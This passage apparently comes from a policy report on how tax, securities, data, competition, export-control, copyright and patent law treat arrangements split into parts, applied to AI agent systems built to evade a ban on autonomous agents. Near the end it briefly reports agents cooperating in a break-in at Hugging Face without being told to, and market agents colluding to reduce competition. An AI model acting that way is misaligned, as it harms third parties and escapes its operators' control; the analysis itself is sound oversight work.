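A change of mind, like Ben's in the last version, can decide a case. McDonald's twice bought restaurants from franchise holders and paid in its own shares, which the sellers later sold. In the first deal, the sellers wanted cash from the beginning. Quimbee's *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner*, a case summary, explains that McDonald's needed to pay in shares for accounting reasons and that the sellers agreed only after being assured they could end up with cash. The Tax Court treated the exchange and the later sale as separate,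 but in 1982 an appeals court reversed that decision and treated them as one transaction.

The second deal led to the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987). In May 1975, Jack Penrod and three relatives exchanged their restaurant companies for 106,464 McDonald's shares, and they sold about 90% of the shares the following January. The court treated the exchange and the sale as separate because it found that Penrod did not intend to sell the shares when he received them. He was starting a rival restaurant chain, and as late as October he had planned to keep about $2 million of the shares as security for a bank loan. The steps in the two deals looked much alike, but the sellers' intentions differed.

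### When several share offerings count as one

US law requires a company that sells shares to register the offering with the SEC and publish detailed information, unless an exemption applies. Exemptions have conditions, such as a limit on the amount raised or on who may buy. One widely used exemption allows sales to no more than 35 people who are not "accredited" investors, a category that covers institutions and people with high incomes or substantial wealth. A company could otherwise sell to 30 non-accredited people in March and 30 more in April and claim the exemption both times. To address this, the SEC uses a doctrine called integration, which treats the two sales as one offering to 60 people.

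In 1962, the SEC published five factors for deciding whether offerings belonged together. Securities Law Blog describes them as a guideline for offerings within a short time of one another. They were whether the offerings:

- were part of a single plan of financing;
- involved the same class of securities;
- took place at about the same time;
- brought in the same type of payment;
- had the same general purpose.

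The list did not specify how many factors had to be present or how much each one counted. Some factors did little to tell offerings apart, since most companies sell shares for cash and spend it on running the business. Over the years the SEC added exceptions and guidance, including a safe harbour (a set of conditions that guarantees protection) for offerings at least six months apart.

The SEC replaced the five factors in November 2020 with a revised Rule 152, which took effect on 15 March 2021. According to Locke Lord's *Integration of Private and Public Offerings 2022* (2022), a law firm's guide, the rule built on a general principle already present in those exceptions. Offerings now stay separate if each one, on its own facts, either meets the conditions of an exemption or complies with the registration rules, whereas the five factors tested how similar the offerings were.

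The rule also has four safe harbours. In outline, they protect:

- offerings at least 30 days apart, with an extra condition if the company advertised the earlier one publicly and the later one depends on an exemption that bans advertising;
- sales to employees under benefit plans, and sales outside the United States;
- a registered offering that follows certain completed or terminated ones;
- an offering under an exemption that permits public advertising, if it follows one that has ended.

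The title of the SEC's release gave its main aim as "Facilitating Capital Formation", and simpler rules would make it easier for companies to raise money in stages. Olshan's *The SEC Rebuilds the Integration Principles Guiding Concurrent Private and Public Offerings*, another law firm's note, reports that the SEC expected little harm to investors because each exemption keeps its own protections, the laws against fraud still apply, and the safe harbours do not cover a plan or scheme to evade registration, even one that technically complies with them.

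That exclusion keeps some of the old uncertainty. O'Melveny notes that the earlier safe harbours contained similar words. Carlton Fields' *SEC Deep-Sixes Offering Integration Test* welcomes the new rule as a simplification but says that it "enigmatically" denies protection to companies that have met its conditions. A company that waits 31 days between offerings may be using the safe harbour as the SEC intended or using it to evade registration, and the timing alone does not show which. The SEC addressed one obvious abuse with a numerical limit instead. Since the 2020 changes, the limit of 35 unaccredited buyers applies to all sales under that exemption in any 90 days.

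The SEC's guide for small businesses warns that companies and their leaders can face penalties if integration leaves an offering without a valid exemption. Companies therefore have a strong reason to stay inside the safe harbours, although the rule does not require them to.

### The UK's general anti-abuse rule

The UK's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), adopted in the Finance Act 2013, lets the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), cancel the tax advantage from an abusive scheme. The rule covers most major taxes, including income tax, corporation tax and inheritance tax, but not value added tax, according to *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* in the British professional magazine *Tax Adviser*.

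Under the rule, a court first asks whether it would be reasonable to conclude that gaining a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of the arrangements. These can include a series of transactions, whether or not anyone was legally bound to complete them, so the lack of a binding contract does not help the taxpayer, although it helped the government in *Gordon*. The court then asks whether the arrangements were abusive, which means that they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax rules.

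Lawyers call the second stage the double reasonableness test. A judge who personally finds a scheme unreasonable must still uphold it if a reasonable person could disagree. HMRC has the burden of proof, and relevant circumstances include whether the scheme fits the policy behind the tax rules and whether it contains contrived or abnormal steps. Tax Journal's *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (2013) lists the principles in HMRC's first guidance, under which taxpayers may choose between ordinary courses of action but are no longer free to use any lawful means to reduce their tax. Sutherland had said in Gregory's case that this freedom "cannot be doubted".

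HMRC must also consult an advisory panel, whose members and chair it appoints. HMRC can issue a provisional notice by itself, but Tax Journal's *GAAR advisory panel publishes new opinions* (2017) explains that it needs the panel's opinion before issuing a final one. HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel Terms of Reference 2018* (2018) limits that opinion to whether entering into and carrying out the arrangements was a reasonable course of action. If the taxpayer appeals, the tribunal must take the opinion into account but does not have to follow it. The penalty can reach 60% of the tax at stake.

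The GAAR Advisory Panel issued its first opinion in 2017, four years after the rule began. Ross Martin's *More GAAR Advisory Panel opinions in HMRC's favour* reports that the panel gave four opinions that year, all for HMRC. Drysdale's *Dirty dozen* later reviewed the first 12. At least ten of the published opinions have gone against the schemes: the four from 2017, three on loans in October 2018, two on bonds and options, and one on pension obligations. In April 2022, the panel considered a company owner's repayment of a loan through group companies, and HMRC published that opinion to help people recognise arrangements that may not be abusive.

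In the loan schemes of October 2018, an employer supplied a worker to a customer, paid the worker the minimum wage and lent them most of the remaining fee. It then transferred its right to repayment to a new retirement scheme. Each step was a familiar transaction, but HMRC argued that nobody reasonably expected the worker to repay the loan, according to Ross Martin's *GAAR Panel opinion contractor rewards using loans*. The GAAR Panel found the tax planning unreasonable.

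The count does not prove that the panel favours HMRC, because HMRC chooses which cases to send and has little reason to send weak ones. Several early cases also involved nearly identical schemes, in which companies rewarded employees with gold bullion. The published record may also be incomplete, because HMRC's official collection, *Tax avoidance* (2017, last updated May 2024), includes an opinion only if HMRC can conceal the taxpayer's identity.

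### Certainty, intent and who decides

The American doctrine, the securities rule and the British statute make different compromises:

| | Step transaction doctrine | Rule 152 | UK general anti-abuse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty in advance | Low in close cases, since judges can choose between tests | High inside the safe harbours | High for ordinary planning, lower for unusual schemes |
| Role of intent | Central to the end-result test, less important to the others | Can remove a safe harbour if the company planned to evade registration | A main purpose of gaining a tax advantage brings the rule into play |
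| Who decides | A judge, after the deal | The SEC sets the terms in advance, and courts settle disputes | HMRC acts after a panel's opinion, and a tribunal hears appeals |

Intent here can mean a wish to avoid a legal burden or a plan to reach a particular result. In Gregory's case the Court set aside the wish to avoid tax, and in *King* the court looked for a plan, whatever the motive. A plan is easier to prove because contracts, emails and timing can reveal it. The purpose element in structuring requires the first kind of intent, an aim to avoid the report.

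The main objection to the step transaction doctrine is that people cannot be sure in advance how a court will tax their deal, a concern close to Justice Harlan's in *Gordon*. A binding commitment test would be more predictable, but California Tax Lawyer (2002) reported that most courts thought a strict version far too rigid. Defenders of the doctrine answer that a fully predictable test would also be predictable to evaders, which was the Court of Claims' objection to requiring a binding commitment. The UK's GAAR is partly meant to deter people from trying schemes near the limit of what the law allows.

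The defence is persuasive for someone like Gregory, whose extra company had no other use. But the uncertainty also affects people whose plans change. The Penrods sold their shares in 1976 and waited until 1987 for a decision, even though they had obtained a legal opinion before the deal.

Taxpayers can reduce the uncertainty by asking the government in advance how it will tax a transaction. Minute Maid asked about part of the Tenco merger and had an answer in seven weeks. The Gordons learned from their prospectus that the government would tax their discount, though they disputed the tax anyway. The Penrods' lawyers had drafted a similar request for a ruling, but McDonald's did not want to wait. An advance ruling gives a cautious taxpayer some of the certainty of a precise rule, while the broader standard still applies to everyone else.

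The interdependence test carries over best to AI, because a court can apply it to records of how the parts work together. Most calls in an agent loop would be pointless without the calls around them, and the stored state would show this. The calls in the invoice workflow also depend on each other, so the test can establish only that the parts form one system. A court would still have to apply the sample rule to the whole. The end-result test would work for the single operator, whose prompt states the goal in writing. A binding commitment test would not, because the operator's glue code chooses each call as it runs. The open market would probably fall outside all three tests, because each order is useful by itself. Advance rulings also carry over, and would let a firm with a harmless workflow get an answer before building it.

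## Have technology laws already judged split systems by their combined effect?

Tax and securities law combine transactions that one party has spread over time. Technology firms can also divide a single function among several companies or machines, and lawmakers and judges have addressed this for credit scoring, online platforms, computer chips, television and AI models. Some of their rules set a numerical threshold, while others require a person to judge what the parts do together.

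### A credit score that decides the loan

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the results to banks and other businesses. The leading case on its scores is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to remove entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score, which was 85.96% according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

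Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right was hard to apply here because SCHUFA ran the automated process but the bank refused the loan. The bank could say that its staff had made the decision and used the score only as evidence.

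The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU court whether producing a score is itself a decision when the buyer "draws strongly" on it. The EU judges went through the three conditions in Article 22:

- **A decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges thought it broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
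- **Solely automated.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring met this condition.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found as a fact that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

They concluded that the score was a decision in its own right, because it played "a determining role" in whether the bank lent.

The judges then tested this reading against the alternative, in which the score was only a preparatory step. Under the GDPR, a firm that makes an automated decision must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might owe it but could not provide it, since it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The judges called this a gap in legal protection and said it would create a risk of circumvention. Credit agencies had existed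 since the 1800s, long before Article 22, and the judges did not ask whether SCHUFA and the bank had divided the work to avoid it.

The law therefore prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law authorised it, because the German provision covered the use of scores but not their production.

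Nathan Genicot, writing for Verfassungsblog, welcomed the ruling but pointed out that the same score could count as a decision when one bank relies on it entirely and not when another treats it as one factor among several. SCHUFA has to inform people before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how a buyer will use the score. Genicot suggested treating every credit score as a decision, and noted that US law requires agencies to disclose scores however they are later used. The objection is strong, although an agency could ask its customers how they use its scores and write limits into their contracts.

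The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would list when firms may rely on solely automated decisions and make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier to use but would not settle who makes the decision when two firms share the work.

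### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) has a rule written specifically against splitting. The Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", the large companies whose platforms connect businesses with consumers. It applies to ten categories of service, including search engines, app stores and operating systems. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if:

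- it had an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states;
- the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year;
- the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

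A company could try to stay below these thresholds by dividing one service into several. Article 13(1) therefore forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means in order to circumvent them. The European Commission, which enforces the Act, can still designate a company that does so as a gatekeeper. It can also demand information when it suspects splitting.

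The words "in order to" require proof of purpose, as the structuring offence does. As of October 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 13(1) against any company. It has had little need to, because another part of the Act lets it count related services together without proving intent.

Under the Digital Markets Act's annex on counting users, services in the same category count as one if they share a common purpose, even if they have different web addresses (Caratozzolo, 2024, *The Digital Markets Act in action*). The Commission usually takes the purpose from the Act's definition of the category. On this approach, Amazon's national marketplaces are one service, and so are the versions of Apple's Safari browser for different devices. Caratozzolo concludes that it has become almost impossible for a company to show that two of its services in one category have different purposes.

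Operating systems are the exception, because each is made for a particular kind of device. The Commission therefore counted Apple's phone and tablet systems separately. It still designated the tablet system, iPadOS, in April 2024 after an investigation, because the Act allows it to designate services below the thresholds.

Apple challenged the Commission's decision to treat its App Stores for iPhones, iPads, Macs, Apple TVs and Apple Watches as one service. Counting them separately could have affected whether they met the thresholds, according to SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA*. The EU's General Court ruled against Apple on 8 July 2026. Reuters' *Apple loses challenge against EU's rules over App Store, iPhone rules* quotes the judges as finding that the stores "have the same purpose" of connecting app developers with users, whatever the device. Apple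 had ordinary reasons for building a separate store for each device, so a rule that required intent to evade would probably not have covered them.

Meta instead escaped the Act by removing business users from Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell goods, after the Commission had designated it. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) explains that the Commission ended the designation in April 2025 because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. Like the owners of nonbank banks, Meta gave up one of the features that triggered the law. But the Act protects businesses that depend on large platforms, and those businesses were no longer on Marketplace, so the result is consistent with the Act's aim.

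The thresholds can also cover services that should not count. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), companies over the thresholds have submitted 15 arguments that a service should not count. The Commission accepted seven at once, rejected three and investigated five further. In November 2025, it opened investigations into the cloud computing services of Amazon and Microsoft, which do not meet the thresholds. The thresholds therefore create a presumption that either side can challenge.

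Article 13 also covers gatekeepers that follow the wording of their duties but defeat the purpose. *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* (Franck and Peitz, 2023) proposes a three-step test for this kind of circumvention. An enforcer first identifies the market effect that the duty was meant to produce or prevent, then examines the effect of the suspicious practice, and finally asks whether the two are equivalent in light of the duty's aims. For example, a gatekeeper may not stop a hotel from offering lower prices on other websites. If a booking site charged higher commission to hotels that did so, the effect would be much the same as a ban.

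Franck and Peitz recognise limits to the test. A platform that raises its fees for everyone or redesigns its whole business may produce similar effects, but they think treating this as circumvention would go beyond the powers Article 13 gives. They also note that the Commission can fine a company only if the company could have foreseen that its conduct was illegal. This safeguard matters more for a test of effects than for a numerical limit, which a company can look up.

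### Chips and performance density

US export controls on AI chips use numerical thresholds instead. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China chips that had both high computing performance and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept the performance and slowed the connections in its A800 and H800 chips, which it could then sell to China. Like the 1970 definition of a bank, the rule had two requirements, and a firm could avoid it by giving up whichever was easier to do without.

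BIS revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and defined performance by a single figure:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × M × b

Here M is the greatest number of multiply-and-add operations that the chip can perform, in trillions a second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A threshold on TPP alone would let a buyer replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. BIS therefore added a second measure:

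performance density (PD) = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only the parts of the chip made with advanced transistors. The revised rule controlled data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, a TPP of at least 2,400 and a PD of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a PD of at least 3.2. Exporters could send some of the less dense chips after notifying the government.

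A chip that performs 150 trillion 16-bit multiply-and-add operations a second has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800. If its area is 800 square millimetres, its performance density (PD) is 4,800 ÷ 800, or 6. Cutting the design into equal pieces reduces the TPP of each piece but leaves the PD unchanged, because performance and area fall in proportion.

| Design | TPP of each chip | Area of each chip (mm²) | PD | Controlled? |
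|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large chip | 4,800 | 800 | 6 | Yes |
| Two halves | 2,400 | 400 | 6 | Yes |
| Four quarters | 1,200 | 200 | 6 | No, TPP is under 1,600 |
| Nvidia's H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No, PD is under 3.2 |

BIS did not restrict the smallest chips, because a buyer who used many of them would need more equipment and power to do the same work. The density measure therefore prevents evasion by splitting computing power among smaller chips, down to a certain size, and BIS does not need to know the buyer's plans or other purchases.

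The H20 shows the weakness of such a rule. Nvidia designed it for China with a large area and a TPP just below 2,400, and sold it without a licence. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China would now require one, so officials had to supplement the thresholds with a decision about a particular product. They later began to grant licences. In January 2026, BIS eased its policy further by agreeing to consider applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Performance density remained part of the test for which chips need a licence.

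### Aereo's antennas

In *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court judged a divided system by comparing it with a familiar one. Aereo let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet without paying the broadcasters. It kept thousands of antennas, each the size of a small coin, in a central building. When a subscriber chose a programme, the system assigned them an antenna, made a personal copy of the programme and streamed it to them a few seconds behind the broadcast. Subscribers watching the same programme used different antennas and different copies.

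US copyright law gives the owner of a programme the right to control who performs it "publicly". Based on its design, Aereo argued that the subscriber performed the programme because Aereo only supplied equipment, and that no transmission was public because each went to one person.

The Court rejected both of Aereo's arguments by six votes to three. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion relied on the history of the law. In 1968 and 1974, the Court had held that early cable systems, which picked up broadcasts with a shared antenna and sent them to subscribers by wire, did not perform the programmes. Congress changed the law in 1976 to reverse those decisions. Breyer found that Aereo had an "overwhelming likeness" to the cable companies that Congress meant to cover. The main difference was that Aereo's system did nothing until a subscriber chose a programme, and neither the subscriber nor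 the broadcaster would notice that difference.

The second argument failed for a similar reason. The statute covers transmissions to the public "by means of any device or process", whether people receive them together or separately. Breyer concluded that a company could transmit one performance to the public through many individual transmissions.

Justice Antonin Scalia, in a dissent joined by two others, objected to judging Aereo by its resemblance to cable television. Courts had normally held a company directly liable only if it made the choice that led to the copying or performance. Aereo's subscribers chose the programmes, so he compared it to a copy shop that gives its customers library cards. He said the majority had replaced the usual rule with a "looks-like-cable-TV" standard without explaining which similarities mattered, so a company planning a new service could not tell how much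 of it to change. Scalia agreed that Aereo's business probably should not be allowed, but thought other copyright claims or a new law should deal with it.

Scalia's criticism was accurate, since the opinion lists similarities without saying how many are enough. The decision has had smaller effects than he feared, partly because Breyer said that it did not settle the status of cloud computing and other services. In 2017, two federal appeals courts held that the ordinary test of who made the choice still applied after *Aereo*.

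Aereo closed its service within days of the ruling. It then argued that, if it resembled a cable company, it should qualify for the fixed-price copyright licence available to cable systems. The Copyright Office disagreed, a federal judge barred Aereo from streaming live broadcasts, and the company filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. Aereo bore the legal burdens of a cable system without the benefits, and any firm that a court judges by resemblance runs the same risk.

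### AI rules that count the whole

Two AI laws address splitting by adding up the work of building a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the Act's explanatory text, this includes computation used to improve the model before release, such as generating artificial training data and fine-tuning (further training for particular skills). If a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the main training run, 3 × 10^24 to generate training data and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, each stage is below the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above it.

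California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) similarly counts toward its threshold of 10^26 operations any later fine-tuning and other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model.

These rules would stop a developer from dividing one training run into stages. Unlike Aguirre's proposed count, they do not add together models that different companies trained separately, and they do not take glue code into account.

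An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went further. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The duty extended to derivatives of the model, including a copy "combined with other software", so a developer could not have avoided it by arguing that the harm came from an agent a customer had built around the model.

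On its own, that definition might have made developers responsible for almost any program that used their models. The bill therefore excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause that harm. A court would have had to compare what the software could do with and without the model. This test is sensible for one large model inside a simple loop, where the model provides nearly all the capability. It would be much harder to apply to a system of many small models, and the bill would not have covered such a system at all if none of its models had crossed the training threshold.

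Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, omits the derivative clause, so no court has interpreted that clause.

### Numbers and judgments

| Rule | How it treats the parts | What happened |
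|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Judges how strongly one firm's decision depends on another's score | The EU court applied it to the score |
| Digital Markets Act | Adds up users, with a judgment about which services belong together | The General Court upheld it against Apple |
| Chip export rule | Measures density, which splitting does not change | Nvidia designed a chip just below the limits, and officials then restricted it individually |
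| *Aereo* | Judges likeness to a cable system | The service closed |
| EU AI Act and SB 53 | Add up training computation | Both are in force, but neither counts glue code |
| SB 1047 | Judges whether the model contributed to the combined system's harm | The governor vetoed it |

The numerical rules were easier to follow but also easier to design around. Chip makers could calculate the exact limits, and BIS had to change its measure within a year. The rules based on judgment did better in court but left firms less sure of their legal position, as Genicot and Scalia both complained.

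The courts accepted these judgments because the wording of the laws allowed them. The GDPR left "decision" undefined, the Digital Markets Act required officials to consider common purpose, and the Copyright Act covered "any device or process". By contrast, the Federal Reserve lost its case on nonbank banks because Congress had listed specific transactions. These examples include few failures, so they do not show that courts generally favour functional tests.

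The SCHUFA test carries over well to AI because it depends on whether a person's approval makes a difference. If the firm in the contract group that holds the bank account carries out almost every action the planning service proposes, a court could treat the proposal as the decision. The Digital Markets Act's combination of a presumption and individual review would also work, though it depends on a list of services with defined purposes, and general AI systems have no defined purpose. Performance density does not carry over easily, because no known measurement of a single AI call shows what the whole system does. A resemblance test would suit the contract group, which looks much like the single operator from outside, but the open market has no obvious counterpart to compare it with.

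## Who would answer for an assembled system, and who could see it?

A court that treated several services as one system would still have to decide who operates it. That is easy when one firm writes the code connecting the services, and much harder when the work passes between firms. American patent law has a rule for this problem because companies have avoided method patents by leaving one step to somebody else.

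### A patented method with one step missing

*Limelight v. Akamai* concerned a method of delivering websites quickly. Akamai stored its customers' large files, such as videos, on servers in many places so that visitors could fetch them from nearby. It held the exclusive licence to a patent on the method, which included "tagging", or marking the files to be stored on the servers. Its competitor Limelight performed several of the steps but required customers to do their own tagging. Akamai sued in 2006, and a jury awarded it more than $40 million.

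Limelight avoided liability because the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had held in another case in 2008 that one party must either perform every step of a patented method or exercise "control or direction" over the whole process. When Limelight's case reached the court, a panel of its judges thought the customers' tagging would count as Limelight's only if the customers were its agents or had a contractual duty to tag. Limelight's contracts did tell customers to tag the files they wanted stored, but the panel decided that this gave Limelight no control over them.

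The full Federal Circuit then ruled that Limelight could still be liable for inducing, or encouraging, infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2014. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that nobody can induce an infringement that never happened, and that none had happened if no single party was responsible for all the steps. If inducement didn't require an actual infringement, a company that paid someone to do one step of a twelve-step process might be liable even if nobody did the other eleven.

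Alito acknowledged that companies might evade patents by dividing a patented method's steps with people they neither direct nor control. He blamed this on the Federal Circuit's narrow rule about responsibility. The Supreme Court had assumed that rule was correct without deciding whether it was, and he left the Federal Circuit free to reconsider it.

Akamai also argued that when two people divide the elements of a crime between them, both are guilty. Alito accepted that this was the common law rule but doubted that Congress had meant it to apply to patents. If breaching a ban on autonomous agents were a crime, prosecutors could therefore start from a rule that patent owners could not use. They would normally still have to prove that each participant knew about the joint plan.

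The opinion also describes a 1972 case in which a manufacturer exported the parts of a patented machine for foreign customers to assemble. The Supreme Court found no infringement because nobody had assembled the machine in the United States. Congress later made it an infringement to supply all or a substantial portion of the components in a way that actively induces their assembly abroad. A similar rule for AI could cover a vendor that sells a set of permitted services with instructions for turning them into a forbidden agent, even if the vendor never runs one.

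### Direction or control

The Federal Circuit took up the invitation in August 2015 and unanimously widened its rule. Midpage's *Akamai Technologies Inc. v. Limelight*, a case summary, explains that a company now answers for steps that others perform if it directs or controls them. That includes making some benefit conditional on performing the steps, and setting the manner or timing of the performance. The participants also answer for one another's steps if they form a joint enterprise, which requires:

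- an agreement;
- a common purpose;
- a shared financial interest;
- an equal right of control.

Limelight let customers use its network only if they tagged their files, and its contracts, setup process and technical guidance determined how they did so. The court attributed the tagging to Limelight and reinstated the jury's $45.5 million verdict (Coe, 2015, *$45M Web IP Verdict Against Limelight Reinstated By Fed. Circ*).

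The law firm McKool Smith quotes the court as saying that judges should in future decide attribution "in the context of the particular facts presented". Critics objected that a company may not know how its customers and suppliers do their part, and so cannot tell in advance whether the combination infringes. This objection is weak when the company set the conditions, as Limelight did, but stronger when it merely sells into a longer chain.

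They also complained that patent infringement does not require intent, so a rule meant to stop deliberate splitting would also catch companies that were not trying to avoid a patent. Not having to prove intent is partly an advantage for a regulator. Prosecutors in a structuring case have to prove that the customer meant to avoid a report, while Akamai only had to prove how Limelight dealt with its customers. But it would be harsh to send someone to prison on that evidence alone.

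### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, the firm that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. A firm that only uses the system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties. Article 25 turns a later firm into the provider in three situations, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 25* and the analysis by Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*. The firm must have:

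- put its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modified a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changed the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If a company buys a general-purpose assistant and uses it to reject job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because recruitment is a high-risk use. It must then manage the system's risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. As with the patent rule, responsibility under Article 25 depends on what a firm did, whatever it calls itself in a contract.

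The new provider may be unable to meet all these duties. For example, it must show that the training data were suitable, but only the model's developer knows what they were. Article 25 requires the original provider of a system to cooperate and share information. But Hacker and Holweg point out that negotiators removed the developers of general-purpose models from this duty.

Writing glue code does not usually make an operator responsible for the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an operator takes on that responsibility when modifying the model uses roughly one-third of the computation that originally trained it, and Hacker and Holweg think that prompts, tool calls and coordinating software fall outside this rule. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent built on another firm's model involves two regulated objects, the model and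 the system, and that different firms may be responsible for each. Running an online shop is not a high-risk use, so Article 25 would not apply to the firm in the earlier example, however long its system ran without approval.

The article is also largely untested. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028 and that the Commission's AI Office is still writing guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain.

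### Oversight of the coordinating software

Hacker, a lawyer, and Holweg, who studies business operations, call for "a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer". Orchestration means coordinating several agents, which includes dividing a task, choosing which agent does each part, keeping a shared memory, checking results and pausing for human approval. Glue code does the same work, although a language model may now make many of these choices.

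They consider an "Article 25 for agents". Whoever built a general-purpose model into a widely reusable agent would become the provider of that agent and would have duties covering its use of tools, the limits on its autonomy and the consequences of long chains of actions. They see several advantages:

- One check at the source would cost less than a check by every customer.
- The surrounding software can create risks that the model alone would not.
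- An agent made from small models could be dangerous even if none of them had strict duties of its own.
- Some powerful agents have no high-risk use on the Act's list, such as one that writes and installs security updates on computers around the world.

But they argue that most of the risk comes from the model, whose developer already has duties, and that an agent mainly channels what the model can do. They add that new rules would burden the many small firms that build agents, and that laws on cybersecurity and product liability already cover part of the danger. They conclude that there is "no major urgency for regulatory reform" and propose smaller changes, including set intervals for human review of high-risk agents and a duty on model developers to share information with firms that become providers.

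This conclusion is cautious for people who want a fundamental shift. Their claim that agents mostly channel the model's abilities also fits poorly with the ARC-AGI-3 results, which depended heavily on the harness. But they are considering safety duties for lawful products. A ban on autonomous agents gives a stronger reason to regulate coordination, because the coordinating software determines whether the system waits for a person.

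### The four arrangements

In both the *invoice workflow* and the *single operator*, one firm decides when to call each service and pays for the result, so a court could attribute the services' work to it under the 2015 rule. The firm could not blame its software either. Hacker and Holweg describe a Canadian case in which Air Canada's website chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate agent, but the tribunal treated it as part of the website and held the airline liable.

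Article 25 would add little in these two cases. Nannini and colleagues list invoice processing among common uses of agents, and it is high-risk only if it involves judging creditworthiness. The single operator's system could start screening job applicants on its own, a high-risk use. But Article 25 is written for cases where a firm changes a system's purpose, and here no person would have decided to change it. A court could reasonably say that the operator made the change by setting such a broad goal, but the article does not settle this.

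The *contract group* is harder. A joint enterprise requires all four elements, so the firms could avoid forming one by dropping whichever element is easiest to do without, much as companies did with the 1970 definition of a bank. For example, they could charge each other fixed fees so that they share no financial interest. If they gave up equal control instead, one firm would probably end up directing the others, and the 2015 rule would cover that firm. The most likely candidate is the firm that runs the planning service, because its software chooses each step and the others earn their fees by carrying it out. The rule is weakest against a group in which every firm has some influence, none has the final say and payment does not depend on following instructions, though such a group would also find it difficult to run a business.

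In the *open market*, a report service directs the translator it hires, but only for that order, and it may know nothing about the translator's own suppliers. The participants share no agreement or purpose. Under Article 25, each service could have a provider while the assembled system had none.

The parts might also begin to work together without anyone arranging it. METR reported in August 2026 that agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart cooperated in the July break-in at Hugging Face, although no operator had planned it. OpenAI ran those agents and could answer for them, but agents in an open market would belong to many firms. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which AI agents in markets divided up products or reduced competition without being told to. They argue that auditing one agent at a time would miss such behaviour.

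ThreatCluster's *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges risks that emerge only from interactions between agents. The code does not specify how to reduce those risks or whether model developers bear any responsibility for them.

Tort law offers a partial answer, which Akamai also raised in the Supreme Court. If several people each put a negligible amount of pollution into a stream, all of them can be liable when the total causes harm. People harmed by a system assembled on an open market could make a similar claim against everyone who contributed, but only after the harm had happened, and they would have to find out whose services took part.

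### What each company can see

The operator of the online shop has nearly all the evidence in one place, because its stored state shows the goal, the actions and any approvals. Other companies see only parts of the system:

| Company | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The customer's account, the text of each prompt and reply, and the timing of calls | What the glue code did with a reply, and whether a person approved it first |
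| Tool provider, such as an email service | The account and each action it carries out | The overall goal, and whether a person or a model chose the action |
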